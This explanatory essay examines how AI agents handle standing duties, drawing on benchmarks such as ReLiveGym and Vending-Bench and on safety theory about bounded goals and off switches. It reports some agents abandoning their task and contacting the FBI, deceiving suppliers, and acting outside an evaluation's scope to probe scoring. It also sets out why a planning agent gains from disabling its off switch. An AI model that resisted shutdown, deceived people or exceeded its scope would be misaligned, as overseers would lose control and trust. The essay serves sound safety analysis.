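A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software around the model, to act. The harness sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. When the model replies with a tool call, such as a web search, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The harness repeats this until the model replies without calling a tool, and treats that reply as the final answer.

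The loop therefore ends based on the form of the model's reply. A TOTE unit checks the nail before it exits, but this loop ends whenever the model writes that the work is done, whether or not it is. The loop also has no way to wait. A model that has delivered today's report and must deliver another tomorrow can only end the run or keep making pointless tool calls. For a standing duty, the harness has to wait and then call the model again.

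### What tasks that end can't measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of what such agents can do, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

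The 16-hour horizon measures the amount of work in a single task that a tester starts. It doesn't show that anyone can leave the agent alone for 16 hours, let alone 16 days. Suppose an agent has to compile a news digest every day for a month, and each digest would take a person 20 minutes, which is well within the horizon. If the agent had a 98% chance of success each day, independent of the other days, it would have only a 55% chance of getting through 30 days without a miss. Failures may also be linked, since an agent that loses track of its duty could miss many days in a row, and scores on separate tasks can't show whether this happens.

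Longer tests don't necessarily show whether an agent resumes work at the right time when there is something new to do. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines, notes that tests of long-horizon work commonly set a defined goal that takes longer to reach. Such tests show how long an agent can keep working before it finishes.

### Replaying a month of real events

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight standing duties over simulated weeks. It used news articles, Reddit posts, company filings, market prices, and Polymarket betting odds on future events, each with the time it appeared. All of this data dates from March 2026 or later, after the known end of the models' training data, so the models should not have known what would happen.

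A simulated clock controls what the agent can see. At noon on 6 March, a search returns only articles that had appeared by then. The clock moves only when the agent waits, so the model's computation takes no simulated time. This favours the agents when minutes matter. In one run, a model resumed at 13:40 on the day of a US employment report and issued an alert one minute before the price moved. If searching and replying had taken two minutes, the alert would have been too late.

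Three of the duties show the range:

- For the daily digest, the agent lists ten Reddit posts from the previous day that drew at least 50 comments. It does this once a day for 30 days, and a missed day scores zero.
- For breakout news detection, it watches eight Polymarket markets for four weeks. It has to announce an abrupt price move, with the right direction and a supporting article, up to 24 hours before the move starts.
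- For popularity prediction, it recommends up to ten new Reddit posts a day that it expects to draw 50 comments within 24 hours. Credit for a correct choice falls steadily from full, when the post appears, to zero six hours later.

Each digest is a finishable goal, but finishing one doesn't fulfil the duty, and the agent can't make up for a missed day later. The experiment does have an end, which is given at the start in the instruction, along with a hard spending limit.

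### Sleep, watch or follow a schedule

Jin and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when the model wakes. In the sleep harness, the model sets how long to sleep and the clock jumps ahead by that amount. In the watcher harness, the model writes a program that checks the world at intervals and returns control to the model when it finds something, such as a new headline that mentions the Federal Reserve. The program can run for days without calling the model. In the cron harness, named after a standard scheduling program, a timetable wakes the model, which deals with the situation and stops. The researchers fixed a minimum timetable, such as once a day for the digest and every six hours for breakouts. The model can add wake-ups but can't remove the ones the researchers set.

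The table gives average scores out of 100, with the average cost of running the model in brackets.

| Duty and model | Sleep | Watcher | Cron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily digest, GPT-5.6 luna | 98.9 ($0.43) | 98.9 ($0.16) | 100 ($0.39) |
| Daily digest, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4 ($6.39) | 81.7 ($7.28) | 95.6 ($8.07) |
| Breakout news, GPT-5.6 luna | 11.2 ($4.84) | 15.5 ($7.16) | 14.7 ($10.81) |
| Popularity, GPT-5.6 luna | 43.3 ($4.15) | 38.2 (budget ran out) | 41.9 ($7.84) |
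| Popularity, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.1 ($5.45) | 36.3 ($4.31) | 54.3 ($12.24) |
| Company filings, GPT-5.6 luna | 10.0 ($0.14) | 76.2 ($0.99) | 61.4 ($1.10) |

Cheap models can handle routine duties if the harness suits them. In another of the tasks, reporting three market prices every hour for two weeks, GPT-5.6 terra with the watcher harness got all 1,008 prices right for an average of 23 cents. The model wrote a program that did nearly all the work, so its own part was close to a finite task, and an ordinary loop in the program handled the ongoing duty of reporting each hour.

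The breakout scores are low even compared with random guessing. A score is twice the number of moves the agent caught, divided by the number of alerts it issued plus the total number of moves, which was 88. An agent that kept an alert standing on every market at all times and tossed a coin for the direction would issue about 700 alerts and catch about 44 moves, for a score of 88/788, or 11%. GPT-5.6 luna with the sleep harness did no better, and the highest average for any of the eight models was 16.8%. The duty is hard because it requires forecasting as well as vigilance, so a low score does not by itself show that an agent failed to keep going.

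The study covers only models that were cheap enough to run for simulated weeks. Jin and colleagues left out more powerful models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, when a cheaper model in the same family used up $20 in a single run. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

### Asleep for three weeks

In one run with the sleep harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to deliver one digest a day. It did so for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.

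The spread of scores suggests that such lapses account for much of the drop in scores. With the sleep harness, Haiku's digest score had a standard deviation of 23.6 points between runs. It would have been about 9 if each day had succeeded or failed independently. The estimate is rough because each combination had only three to six runs, but it fits with one bad choice causing failures on many days. Across all the tasks, scores varied more between repeated runs of the same model and harness than between models or harnesses.

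Other agents started badly and did not improve. In popularity prediction, agents with the sleep harness typically chose a waking interval at the start and kept it, and the median interval changed by less than an hour from week to week. A run of Qwen 3.7 Plus that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38.

The interval alone can't explain that gap. If posts appear evenly through the day and an agent recommends the good ones as soon as it wakes, a six-hour interval earns half the possible credit on average, because the posts are anywhere from zero to six hours old. A 12-hour interval earns a quarter, because half the posts are too old to earn anything. Doubling the interval should therefore have halved the score, but the score fell by a factor of seven. The 12-hour run must also have chosen worse posts or made fewer recommendations. Waking every hour would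 have earned about 92% of the possible credit, at a higher cost.

The agents may also have been pursuing a slightly different goal from the one they were scored on. The instruction that Jin and colleagues print defines the score as the share of popular posts caught early, but their reported scores also penalise wrong recommendations.

Two attempted remedies use feedback during the run. One adds a daily summary of past choices and their outcomes to the model's context. It raised average popularity scores in five of six combinations of model and harness. The other starts three agents at once and each day accepts only the output of the best performer so far, dropping the weaker agents on days 2 and 7. This raised the average in all six combinations, for example from 23.9 to 32.1 for Qwen with the sleep harness, but cost 1.61 times as much on average and didn't reliably help with breakouts.

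The first remedy gives an agent that has settled on a poor routine a reason to change, while the second replaces the agent. Replacement worked more consistently, which suggests that these models often fail to revise a routine even when they have evidence against it. This problem is more basic than the loss of plasticity in networks that keep training, since none of these models' weights changed during the month.

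### A vending machine and the FBI

In ReLiveGym the world changes by itself, and the agent's actions hardly affect it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests a duty in which the agent's actions do affect the world. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. At each step, the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) of its history, though it can keep notes.

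Backlund and Petersson removed the usual end condition. Whenever the model replied without calling a tool, the harness sent an automatic message telling it to continue its mission. A run ended only after 2,000 messages or when the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, and every model had runs that failed, usually for a trivial reason. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, when they might not come until later in the day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to load. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the models tried other things and rarely recovered.

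In Sonnet's shortest run, the model declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. For hundreds of messages, the harness kept prompting it to continue, and the model kept replying that there was no longer a business to run. In o3-mini's worst run, the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, and the harness could not execute them.

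Backlund and Petersson argue that full memory doesn't explain these collapses. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped. That figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without it their data give a correlation of 0.81. Even that correlation might arise only because models that use more messages per simulated day reach both points sooner. The order of events is better evidence for their conclusion. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled up.

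In another test without the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than it had with the fee, and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. This suggests that having a cost to cover had kept it working, but five runs of a small model are weak evidence.

### From collapse to poor judgement

These results are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version of the benchmark that lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores only the final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515 (±$1,074) over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the September averages were $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

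The narrow spread matters as much as the average because it means none of Astra's five runs stalled near the starting $500. One such run would have made the figure after the ± sign at least $3,700. The best model now seems able to run the simulated business for a year without the collapses that were common in early 2025.

Astra still falls well short of what is possible. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times Astra's average. No person has made that much in the results cited here, so the gap is uncertain.

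The remaining errors look more like poor business decisions than confusion. In Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs says that GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much and once paid a firm that had gone out of business. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers, which raises the separate question of whether an open-ended objective pushes agents to maximise it.

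The simulation also ends after a year. Because only the bank balance counts, an agent that knows the date should let its stock run out in the last weeks, whereas a shopkeeper who means to stay in business would keep reordering.

Real businesses test agents without such an artificial final day. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in company offices, with agents making all the business decisions. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise and run real businesses. One business that sells funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503, and another that sells translations had made one sale and lost $104. A few young businesses are weak evidence, but making a profit in simulation clearly doesn't guarantee making one in a real business.

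### Does the goal drift?

An agent can also fail at a standing duty by gradually shifting to another goal, which researchers call goal drift. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for it by giving agents an explicit goal in a simulated stock market and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But all the models drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text.

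A typical run of the first Vending-Bench used about 25 million tokens. Keeping a goal for 100,000 tokens, a 250th of that, is weak evidence that an agent would keep it through a month of work. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may drift less.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose a remedy based on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. They call the approach agent cybernetics, and hold that an agent which runs indefinitely needs goal homeostasis, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature within limits. Their design has two loops:

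- A fast loop keeps the agent on its present goal. It puts the original instruction back into the model's context at intervals, maintains a list of current goals and watches for signs of drift.
- A slow loop reconsiders the goal when the fast loop keeps failing. It can reformulate the goal, divide it up or ask a person. Wang and colleagues call this re-anchoring.

For a programming agent, they recommend a reminder every 20 to 50 steps that lists the original specification, what the agent has completed, what remains and which requirements are failing. If the same requirements fail at several reminders in a row, the slow loop takes over. For a research agent, the fast loop would flag any search query too different from the original question.

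The design resembles the second level that Marken and Powers added to their tracking model, which acted when the first loop made things worse. But a tracking loop can measure the distance between cursor and target, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how far an agent has moved from a goal expressed in words. Similarity between queries and the original question is a poor substitute, because an agent that repeated the question endlessly would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore add a separate check on the variety of queries. The designer then has to balance two thresholds, and Wang and colleagues don't derive a value for either.

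They call their recommendations specific and falsifiable, but support them with theory and typical failures rather than experiments. ReLiveGym offers some indirect evidence. When an agent's history grew too long, the harness for the digest task discarded the oldest parts but always kept the instruction, so the Haiku agent that slept for three weeks still had its instruction in context. Keeping the goal in context was not enough in that run, although a fresh reminder at the end of the context might have worked better than an instruction at the beginning.

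A reminder triggered by the model's step count can't arrive during a three-week sleep, so the fast loop would need to run on the harness's clock. In the Vending-Bench collapses, the agent's beliefs were wrong before its goal changed. In control-loop terms, the sensor failed before the set point moved. Reminding the agent to sell drinks would not have told it that the drinks were arriving that afternoon.

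### The model's fault or the harness's?

The model chose how long to sleep, but the harness contributed to the oversleeping by allowing a three-week sleep during a daily duty. A 24-hour limit would have prevented it. Haiku's digest score was 95.6 with the cron harness, so the same model could do the work when something else woke it. The misread delivery date was more clearly the model's error, although a harness that reported each delivery before the agent tried to restock would have hidden the weakness.

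Jin and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the harness and the particular pairing of the two, using the five strongest models for each task. The harness accounted for 31% in both of the tasks that required a web browser, and the model accounted for 44% in a task that involved recognising when a news question had been settled. In popularity prediction, the pairing accounted for 38%, so the best harness for such a task depends on the model. GPT-5.6 terra scored 65.1 there with the watcher and 18.8 with cron, while Qwen scored 26.3 and 38.7.

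Evidence from real deployments is harder to interpret. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a shop, and IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the shop did better in its second phase. It also reports that the team had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles together, so we can't tell which change helped.

Letting a model repair the harness gives mixed results. Jin and colleagues had a programming agent rewrite the harness for breakout detection every three days. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the rewriter, the average score rose from 11.2 to 13.3, though the three runs varied too much for this to be firm evidence of improvement. Among other changes, Sol limited how long the agent could sleep. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the score fell to 7.3. Luna had written rigid rules, including 47 patterns copied from headlines that preceded earlier price moves, and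 these rules didn't hold for the next three days.

### Is a scheduler enough?

A defender of finishable goals can reply that no agent needs a standing duty, because a scheduler can issue a finite task every morning and the model can complete it and stop. The cron harness is a fair test of this proposal. Across the models, it beat the sleep harness on breakouts and on both browser tasks. These differences were statistically significant, though about one of the 24 possible comparisons would reach that level by chance. Cron also made repeated runs more alike on several tasks. In the hourly price reports, the standard deviation between runs was 4.7 points with cron and 27.5 with sleep.

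Cron did worse when the right response was usually to do nothing. One duty was to maintain probability forecasts for 60 questions, scored so that always forecasting the average rate earns zero. GPT-5.6 terra scored 34.2 with the watcher, 16.6 with sleep and −5.4 with cron. Agents woke most often under cron, and as they repeatedly reviewed their forecasts they moved them closer to certainty, which made many of them confidently wrong. A finite task such as "review the forecasts" may lead an agent to change something even when nothing has happened.

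A timetable can also miss an event that the agent could have anticipated. Among runs of the GPT-5.6 models, one with the sleep harness and three with the watcher timed a wake-up for the US employment report. None of the cron runs did, although the agents could have added one. Waking a model also doesn't guarantee that it will work. One Qwen run did nothing at every scheduled wake-up for a month.

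Even where a scheduler is sufficient, it only moves the ongoing activity from the agent to the scheduler. Someone also has to choose the timetable. The researchers chose it in ReLiveGym, so some of cron's advantage reflects what they knew about each duty. Choosing a timetable is easy for a daily digest, but no one knows the right one for breaking news beforehand.

The arrangement does put the decision to continue in a simple program that a person can inspect and switch off, which is a practical advantage over leaving it to the model. It also allows a harness to distinguish "there is nothing to do until tomorrow" from "this duty is over", which the usual loop does not separate. Sonnet's attempt to close its business shows that an agent also needs a way to report that it is stuck. The model could act or wait, but the harness did not recognise such reports and answered each one with another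 order to carry on. If the harness had passed the first report to a person, that person might have ended the episode by replying that the delivery was due that afternoon.

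## Filling a cauldron and holding a level: do bounded objectives bound behaviour?

The vending-machine agents had an open-ended objective, because a business that has made money can always make more. Some researchers hope an agent will be safer if its objective is either to finish a task, such as filling a tank, or to hold a level, such as keeping the tank half full. Both kinds of objective limit what counts as success, but an agent may still take extreme measures to achieve it.

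### The broom that keeps fetching water

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares calls this a fairly realistic picture of how an AI system could go wrong. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has used the same example.

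Suppose the broom's program assigns a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The goal looks modest because the broom can never score more than 1, whereas a broom that scored a point for every bucket would have a reason to overfill the cauldron.

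However, the broom can't be certain that it has succeeded. The cauldron may have a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. Suppose the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, and another check would raise this to 99.9%. The check is worth 0.009 because the broom can add water if it finds that the cauldron isn't full. Out of 1,000 such cauldrons, 10 would not be full, and the broom would find nine of them and top them up. The table assumes that every further check also catches nine tenths of the remaining errors.

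| Check | Probability of a full cauldron afterwards | Gain | Maximiser, checks are free | Maximiser, each check costs 0.001 | Agent told to stop at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 99.9% | 0.009 | Checks | Checks | Has already stopped |
| 2nd | 99.99% | 0.0009 | Checks | Stops | – |
| 3rd | 99.999% | 0.00009 | Checks | – | – |

All three agents have the same finishable goal, but the first never finishes. In the three-block problem, the goal test returns a definite yes, whereas the broom has only a probability that the cauldron is full, which never reaches 1. To limit the broom's effort, a designer has to put a bound in the stopping rule or penalise further work, because a bound in the goal is not enough.

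The right penalties are hard to specify. Soares notes that Mickey cares about many things that the broom's utility leaves out, and sketches a fuller version that subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if someone dies. If another trip with the bucket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a flood, the expected loss under the fuller version is 0.01, which exceeds the 0.009 gain. A broom penalised for floods would therefore stop, but Mickey would have had to think of floods, and everything else that could go wrong, beforehand.

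### Doing a task without trying too hard

Yudkowsky calls an advanced AI system "task-directed" if it carries out limited jobs for its users rather than pursuing some large, long-term goal of its own. Such a system should be resourceful enough to do the job but should not try too hard.

A stopping rule provides only part of this. Suppose the broom is 90% sure that the cauldron is full and has to reach 95%. It could add half a bucket and reach 96%, or divert a river through the workshop and reach 99.99%. Both plans satisfy the rule, so the designer also needs a reason for the broom to prefer the half bucket. Soares divides this problem into three:

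- Mild optimisation means not trying too hard.
- Conservatism means avoiding absurd strategies.
- Impact measures would let a system avoid large consequences that nobody anticipated.

The threshold also applies to the agent's own estimate. If an agent is 95% sure of things that turn out to be true only 70% of the time, it will leave many cauldrons unfilled. Raising the threshold to compensate makes the agent work harder on every task, including those it had already finished.

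A limited task may also have parts that are not limited. Soares gives the example of a subprocess that optimises the system's memory use. If that subprocess became good at finding resources, it could cause trouble even though the main task had an end.

Current language models have difficulty stopping at the right point even in harmless work. *SimulCost* (2026) is a benchmark in which models choose the settings for physics simulations and have to limit the computation used. A simulation converges when making it more detailed no longer changes the answer much. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some models reached convergence early but kept looking for the best possible settings, despite being told explicitly that every attempt added to the total computation. Others accepted the first settings that converged and missed ones that needed less computation. These examples don't show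 how common either error is, but they show that telling a model to limit computation doesn't guarantee that it will take this into account.

### Why an off switch doesn't settle the matter

People could try to switch off a task-directed system that goes wrong. But a broom that predicts the effect of being switched off has a reason to prevent it, because a broom that is off can't fill the cauldron.

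One remedy is to give the broom a utility of 1 for being suspended whenever someone has pressed a suspend button. Suppose the broom has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron if nobody presses the button, and a 99.9% chance of suspending itself properly if somebody does. It would then gain 0.099 in expected utility by getting someone to press the button. If suspending itself were less likely to succeed than filling the cauldron, it would have a reason to keep people away from the button.

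A designer can remove this incentive by adding a correction, θ, to the utility of being suspended:

θ = (best expected utility with the button off) − (best expected utility with the button on)

In the example, θ is 0.9 − 0.999 = −0.099, so both cases are worth 0.9 and the broom no longer gains by influencing the button. Soares points out that this makes the broom behave as if nobody would ever press the button. The broom would not tamper with the button but would have no reason to keep it working either. It might approve a software update that removed the button's code, or build a helper that ignored the button.

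Soares wanted a method that lets operators switch a system off, gives the system no incentive to influence their decision, and gives it a reason to keep the switch working. In 2017, he and his colleagues knew of no method that did all three. Making the task finishable doesn't solve this problem, because the conflict between completing the task and being switched off arises before the task is finished.

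### When too much is as bad as too little

A homeostatic objective scores an agent by how close it keeps some quantity to a set point, so too much is a failure just as too little is. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a formal version based on a 2011 model of animal behaviour. An agent's drive is the distance between its internal state and the ideal state, and the agent tries to minimise this distance on average.

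Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, argues for giving an agent several such objectives at once. The formula that Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, describes can be written as

*U* = −Σ *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *sᵢ*)²

where *xᵢ* is the current level of quantity *i*, *sᵢ* is its set point and *wᵢ* is its importance. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 4 units short of water, and can obtain 8 units in all. The table compares this formula, with both weights set to 1, with a simple total of the units obtained.

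| Food obtained | Water obtained | Total | Homeostatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | −8 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | −32 |

An agent that maximises the total has no reason to prefer one row to another, and if food were slightly easier to get, it would obtain nothing else, whereas a homeostatic agent would obtain both. Pihlakas argues that a homeostatic agent will rest once all its levels are close enough to their set points, and so behave like a task-directed one. He also expects it to accept changes to its set points, because it has no long-term plan that a change would disrupt. He thinks even a safety objective needs a limit, because an agent with an unlimited one might use all its resources to confirm that it was safe.

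The formula does not guarantee rest, though. Suppose an agent's best estimate is that a tank is exactly half full, but the typical error of its gauge is 1 cm. With a weight of 1, the expected penalty is the square of the typical error, which is 1. A gauge twice as accurate would let the agent reduce the penalty to 0.25, and a still better gauge would reduce it further. A set point limits how much water the agent wants in the tank but not how much effort it spends on getting the level right. The agent therefore has the same problem as the broom and needs the same kind of stopping rule. (Pihlakas does say that an approximate match is often enough, but a maximiser will accept one only if its designer includes a tolerance or a cost of effort.)

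A commenter on the essay raises a related objection. An AI system could want exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but also be lazy, finding every action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin, but it might rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness. The copy would then work tirelessly to guard the paperclips.

Pihlakas accepts that this could happen, and says that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He argues that the copy would have a downside for the original, which would be responsible for any harm the copy did to the original's other objectives. He also doubts that the request for 100 paperclips means keeping 100 in the bin forever, because whoever ordered them will probably take them away. In that case the goal is finishable, and nobody needs to guard the bin. The argument about responsibility works only if the original's other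 objectives cover whatever the copy might damage, so the designer again has to list everything that matters.

Having several objectives creates further difficulties, some of which Pihlakas lists. An agent that always attended to its most urgent need would switch too fast between food and water, as in the Dynamics of Action. An objective that the agent can't meet would always be the furthest from its set point and could take up all the agent's effort, so the agent needs some way to give up on it. An agent with more objectives also rests less. If each of ten levels is acceptable 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are acceptable together only 35% of the time.

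### From balancing to maximising

Pihlakas has also tested whether language models can pursue objectives of this kind. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight grid environments for testing agents on themes such as homeostasis and shared resources. The later experiments in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) do not use a grid. Instead, a language model reads the current levels and its latest rewards as text and replies with how much to consume. The experiments used two models and four tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps each.

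| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that grows back | One let it build up and then took too little; the other took too much, though it never used up the resource |
| Keep one quantity at a set point | Both largely succeeded |
| Keep two quantities at their set points | Both often maximised one of them, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Collect two goods, each worth less the more one has | Both often collected only one, but did better after a hint to balance them |

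In both set-point tasks, random changes kept moving the levels off target, so the model had to keep correcting them. In the last task, a limit on total consumption at each step forced the model to choose between the goods. If the value of each good were the square root of the amount collected, 8 units split evenly would be worth 4, while 8 units of one good would be worth about 2.8.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the failures usually followed a period of good play, and that a model that had begun to fail usually didn't recover. Some trials went well to the end. With two set points, one model began to increase its consumption of one quantity at every step.

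The researchers call these failures frequent but do not give a failure rate. They prefer the logs of single runs to averages because failures start at different steps and may involve either objective, so an average could make unbalanced runs look balanced. This is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Even then, ten trials would give only a rough estimate. If five failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

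### Did the models become maximisers?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models under sustained use resemble runaway optimisers, which push one quantity ever higher to the detriment of everything else. But the rewards in the experiment fell when a level went too far above its set point, and the model had this information. A model that kept consuming more may have been maximising consumption, but it was losing reward and so was not maximising its score.

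Pihlakas and colleagues offer several explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to act as if more is better. It may also have added different objectives together, so that success in one could make up for neglect of another. A long, repetitive task may shift a model's internal state towards more extreme behaviour, somewhat as boredom or stress does in people. Or the models may have begun to copy their own recent actions, continuing a pattern after it had stopped being useful.

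The last explanation has the most support. A language model is trained to continue text, and a history in which it consumed 10, 11 and then 12 units suggests 13 as the next number, whatever the set point is. Copying would also explain why one of the models oscillated needlessly in the harvesting task. The tests of goal drift in a simulated stock market also support this explanation. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours it too, but leaves open why runaway behaviour occurs only with several objectives. Running out of memory is a poor explanation, since the models' context was far from full when they began to fail.

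Researchers could test the copying explanation by deleting the record of past actions halfway through a run, leaving only the instructions and the current levels. A model that had been copying itself should go back to balancing, while a model with a general tendency to maximise should fail again. They could also give a model a different player's history. If the model continued a runaway pattern it hadn't started, that would be strong evidence for copying.

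The results may not apply to current models, because the team did most of the work at a hackathon in January and February 2025. The code and output are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiment with newer models. The models had only read a description of the objectives, so the experiment does not test Pihlakas's proposal to train agents on bounded objectives. It does show that a designer can't rely on a bounded objective in the instructions to keep behaviour bounded. Still, the models succeeded with one set point and failed with two, and Pihlakas recommends several.

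### Which goals give an agent a reason to stay on?

The strongest argument against maintenance goals is that the agent always has more to do. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that people will switch an agent off, and the agent could prevent this by disabling the switch. If it has a one-day task that only a shutdown could stop it completing, disabling the switch raises its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If it has to hold a level for 1,000 days without a break, its chance of staying on throughout is only 37%, so disabling the switch raises its chance of success by up to 63 points. The longer task also gives the agent more reason to acquire spare parts, money and anything else it might need later, because it is more likely to need a second pump, for example, over 1,000 days than in one.

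Finishable goals have a problem too, because everything may depend on a single result. The broom scores 1 or 0, so it has a reason to secure the cauldron and keep checking it. An agent that holds a level can correct today's error tomorrow. If it is scored by the share of days on which the level was right, one bad day in 1,000 lowers its score by only 0.001, so it has little reason to take extreme precautions against a single failure. The scoring therefore matters as much as the type of goal. If one bad day made the whole 1,000 days a failure, the agent would have a long future to protect and a reason to avoid any risk.

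Finite tasks have not always kept agents within bounds. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents in an evaluation had acted far outside its scope, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked. This fits the idea that an agent with a finishable goal has a reason to make sure its work counts as finished, but the incident could have other causes.

A designer can weaken an agent's incentive to stay on by limiting its maintenance goal to a period of duty. An agent that has to keep a tank half full only while people leave it running loses nothing when they switch it off. But if it expects the level to fall and lower its score, it would do better to get itself switched off first, so it still has an incentive to influence when people switch it off.

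These arguments apply only to an agent that predicts what will happen if people switch it off and chooses its actions accordingly. The control loop that keeps a cursor on a target has no end condition, but it doesn't resist being switched off, because nothing in it represents the future. So a simple controller with an endless task may be safer than a capable planner with a short one.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest limiting the agent's persistence directly instead of relying on its goals. They define goal persistence as continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles, by changing strategy when the first approach fails. They want to measure it separately from intelligence, along with how rigid an agent's preferences are and how far it acts without asking people. They propose a feedback loop with a set point, in which a simple classifier is trained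 to read persistence from a model's internal activity, and that activity is then adjusted until the reading matches a chosen value.

Boddy and Joseph have not tested the method, and a single control for persistence may be too crude. An agent that gave up more easily might abandon its job at the first obstacle as well as abandoning reckless plans. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should keep high persistence, because those systems have to be reliable. The agents whose failures would do the most damage would then still be the most persistent, and their safety would depend on the limits on their preferences and independence.

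## Mathematics and friendship: practices in place of goals

An agent that only has to fill a cauldron or hold a level may still go to extremes to make sure it succeeds. In *After Orthogonality*, an essay published in The Gradient in February 2026, the philosopher Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. His examples of rational activity include mathematics and friendship. Friends become closer by talking openly, but talking openly is also much of what being close consists of, so closeness is not a separate product of their conversations.

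### What counts as a practice

Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. In mathematics, these might be proofs, the habit of trying a simple case first, a sense of which results matter, and journals. In the practices that interest him, actions that score well by the standards tend to cause later actions that score well.

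The term "practice" comes from Alasdair MacIntyre. His book *After Virtue* (1981) describes practices as cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence and goods that people can get only by taking part. MacIntyre imagines a child who plays chess only to win sweets. The child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice, but someone who wants what chess itself offers would gain nothing by cheating.

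Grietzer credits MacIntyre but does not mention Talbot Brewer, who makes a closely related argument in *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009). Brewer rejects the idea that acting always means trying to produce some state of affairs. People in a good conversation usually can't specify its result beforehand, and they find out what is worth saying by talking. Conversation is atelic, like a stroll, but taking part also improves a person's grasp of how to do it well.

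### Good mathematics leads to more good mathematics

Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who asked in a 2007 essay what makes mathematics good. Tao lists qualities such as elegance, rigour and strength, and concludes that the best work also belongs to a larger story and leads to good work of other kinds. His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which concerns evenly spaced sequences such as 5, 11, 17, 23 in large sets of whole numbers. Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975 using combinatorics. Hillel Furstenberg and Timothy Gowers later proved it again using different branches of mathematics, and in 2004 Ben Green and Tao used the theorem to show that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of every length.

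On Grietzer's reading, a piece of mathematics is excellent partly because it builds on earlier excellent work and tends to lead to more. He compares this to health. A healthy tiger will probably still be healthy in five minutes, because a healthy body maintains itself. This doesn't fully define a healthy tiger, since the same is true of a healthy human.

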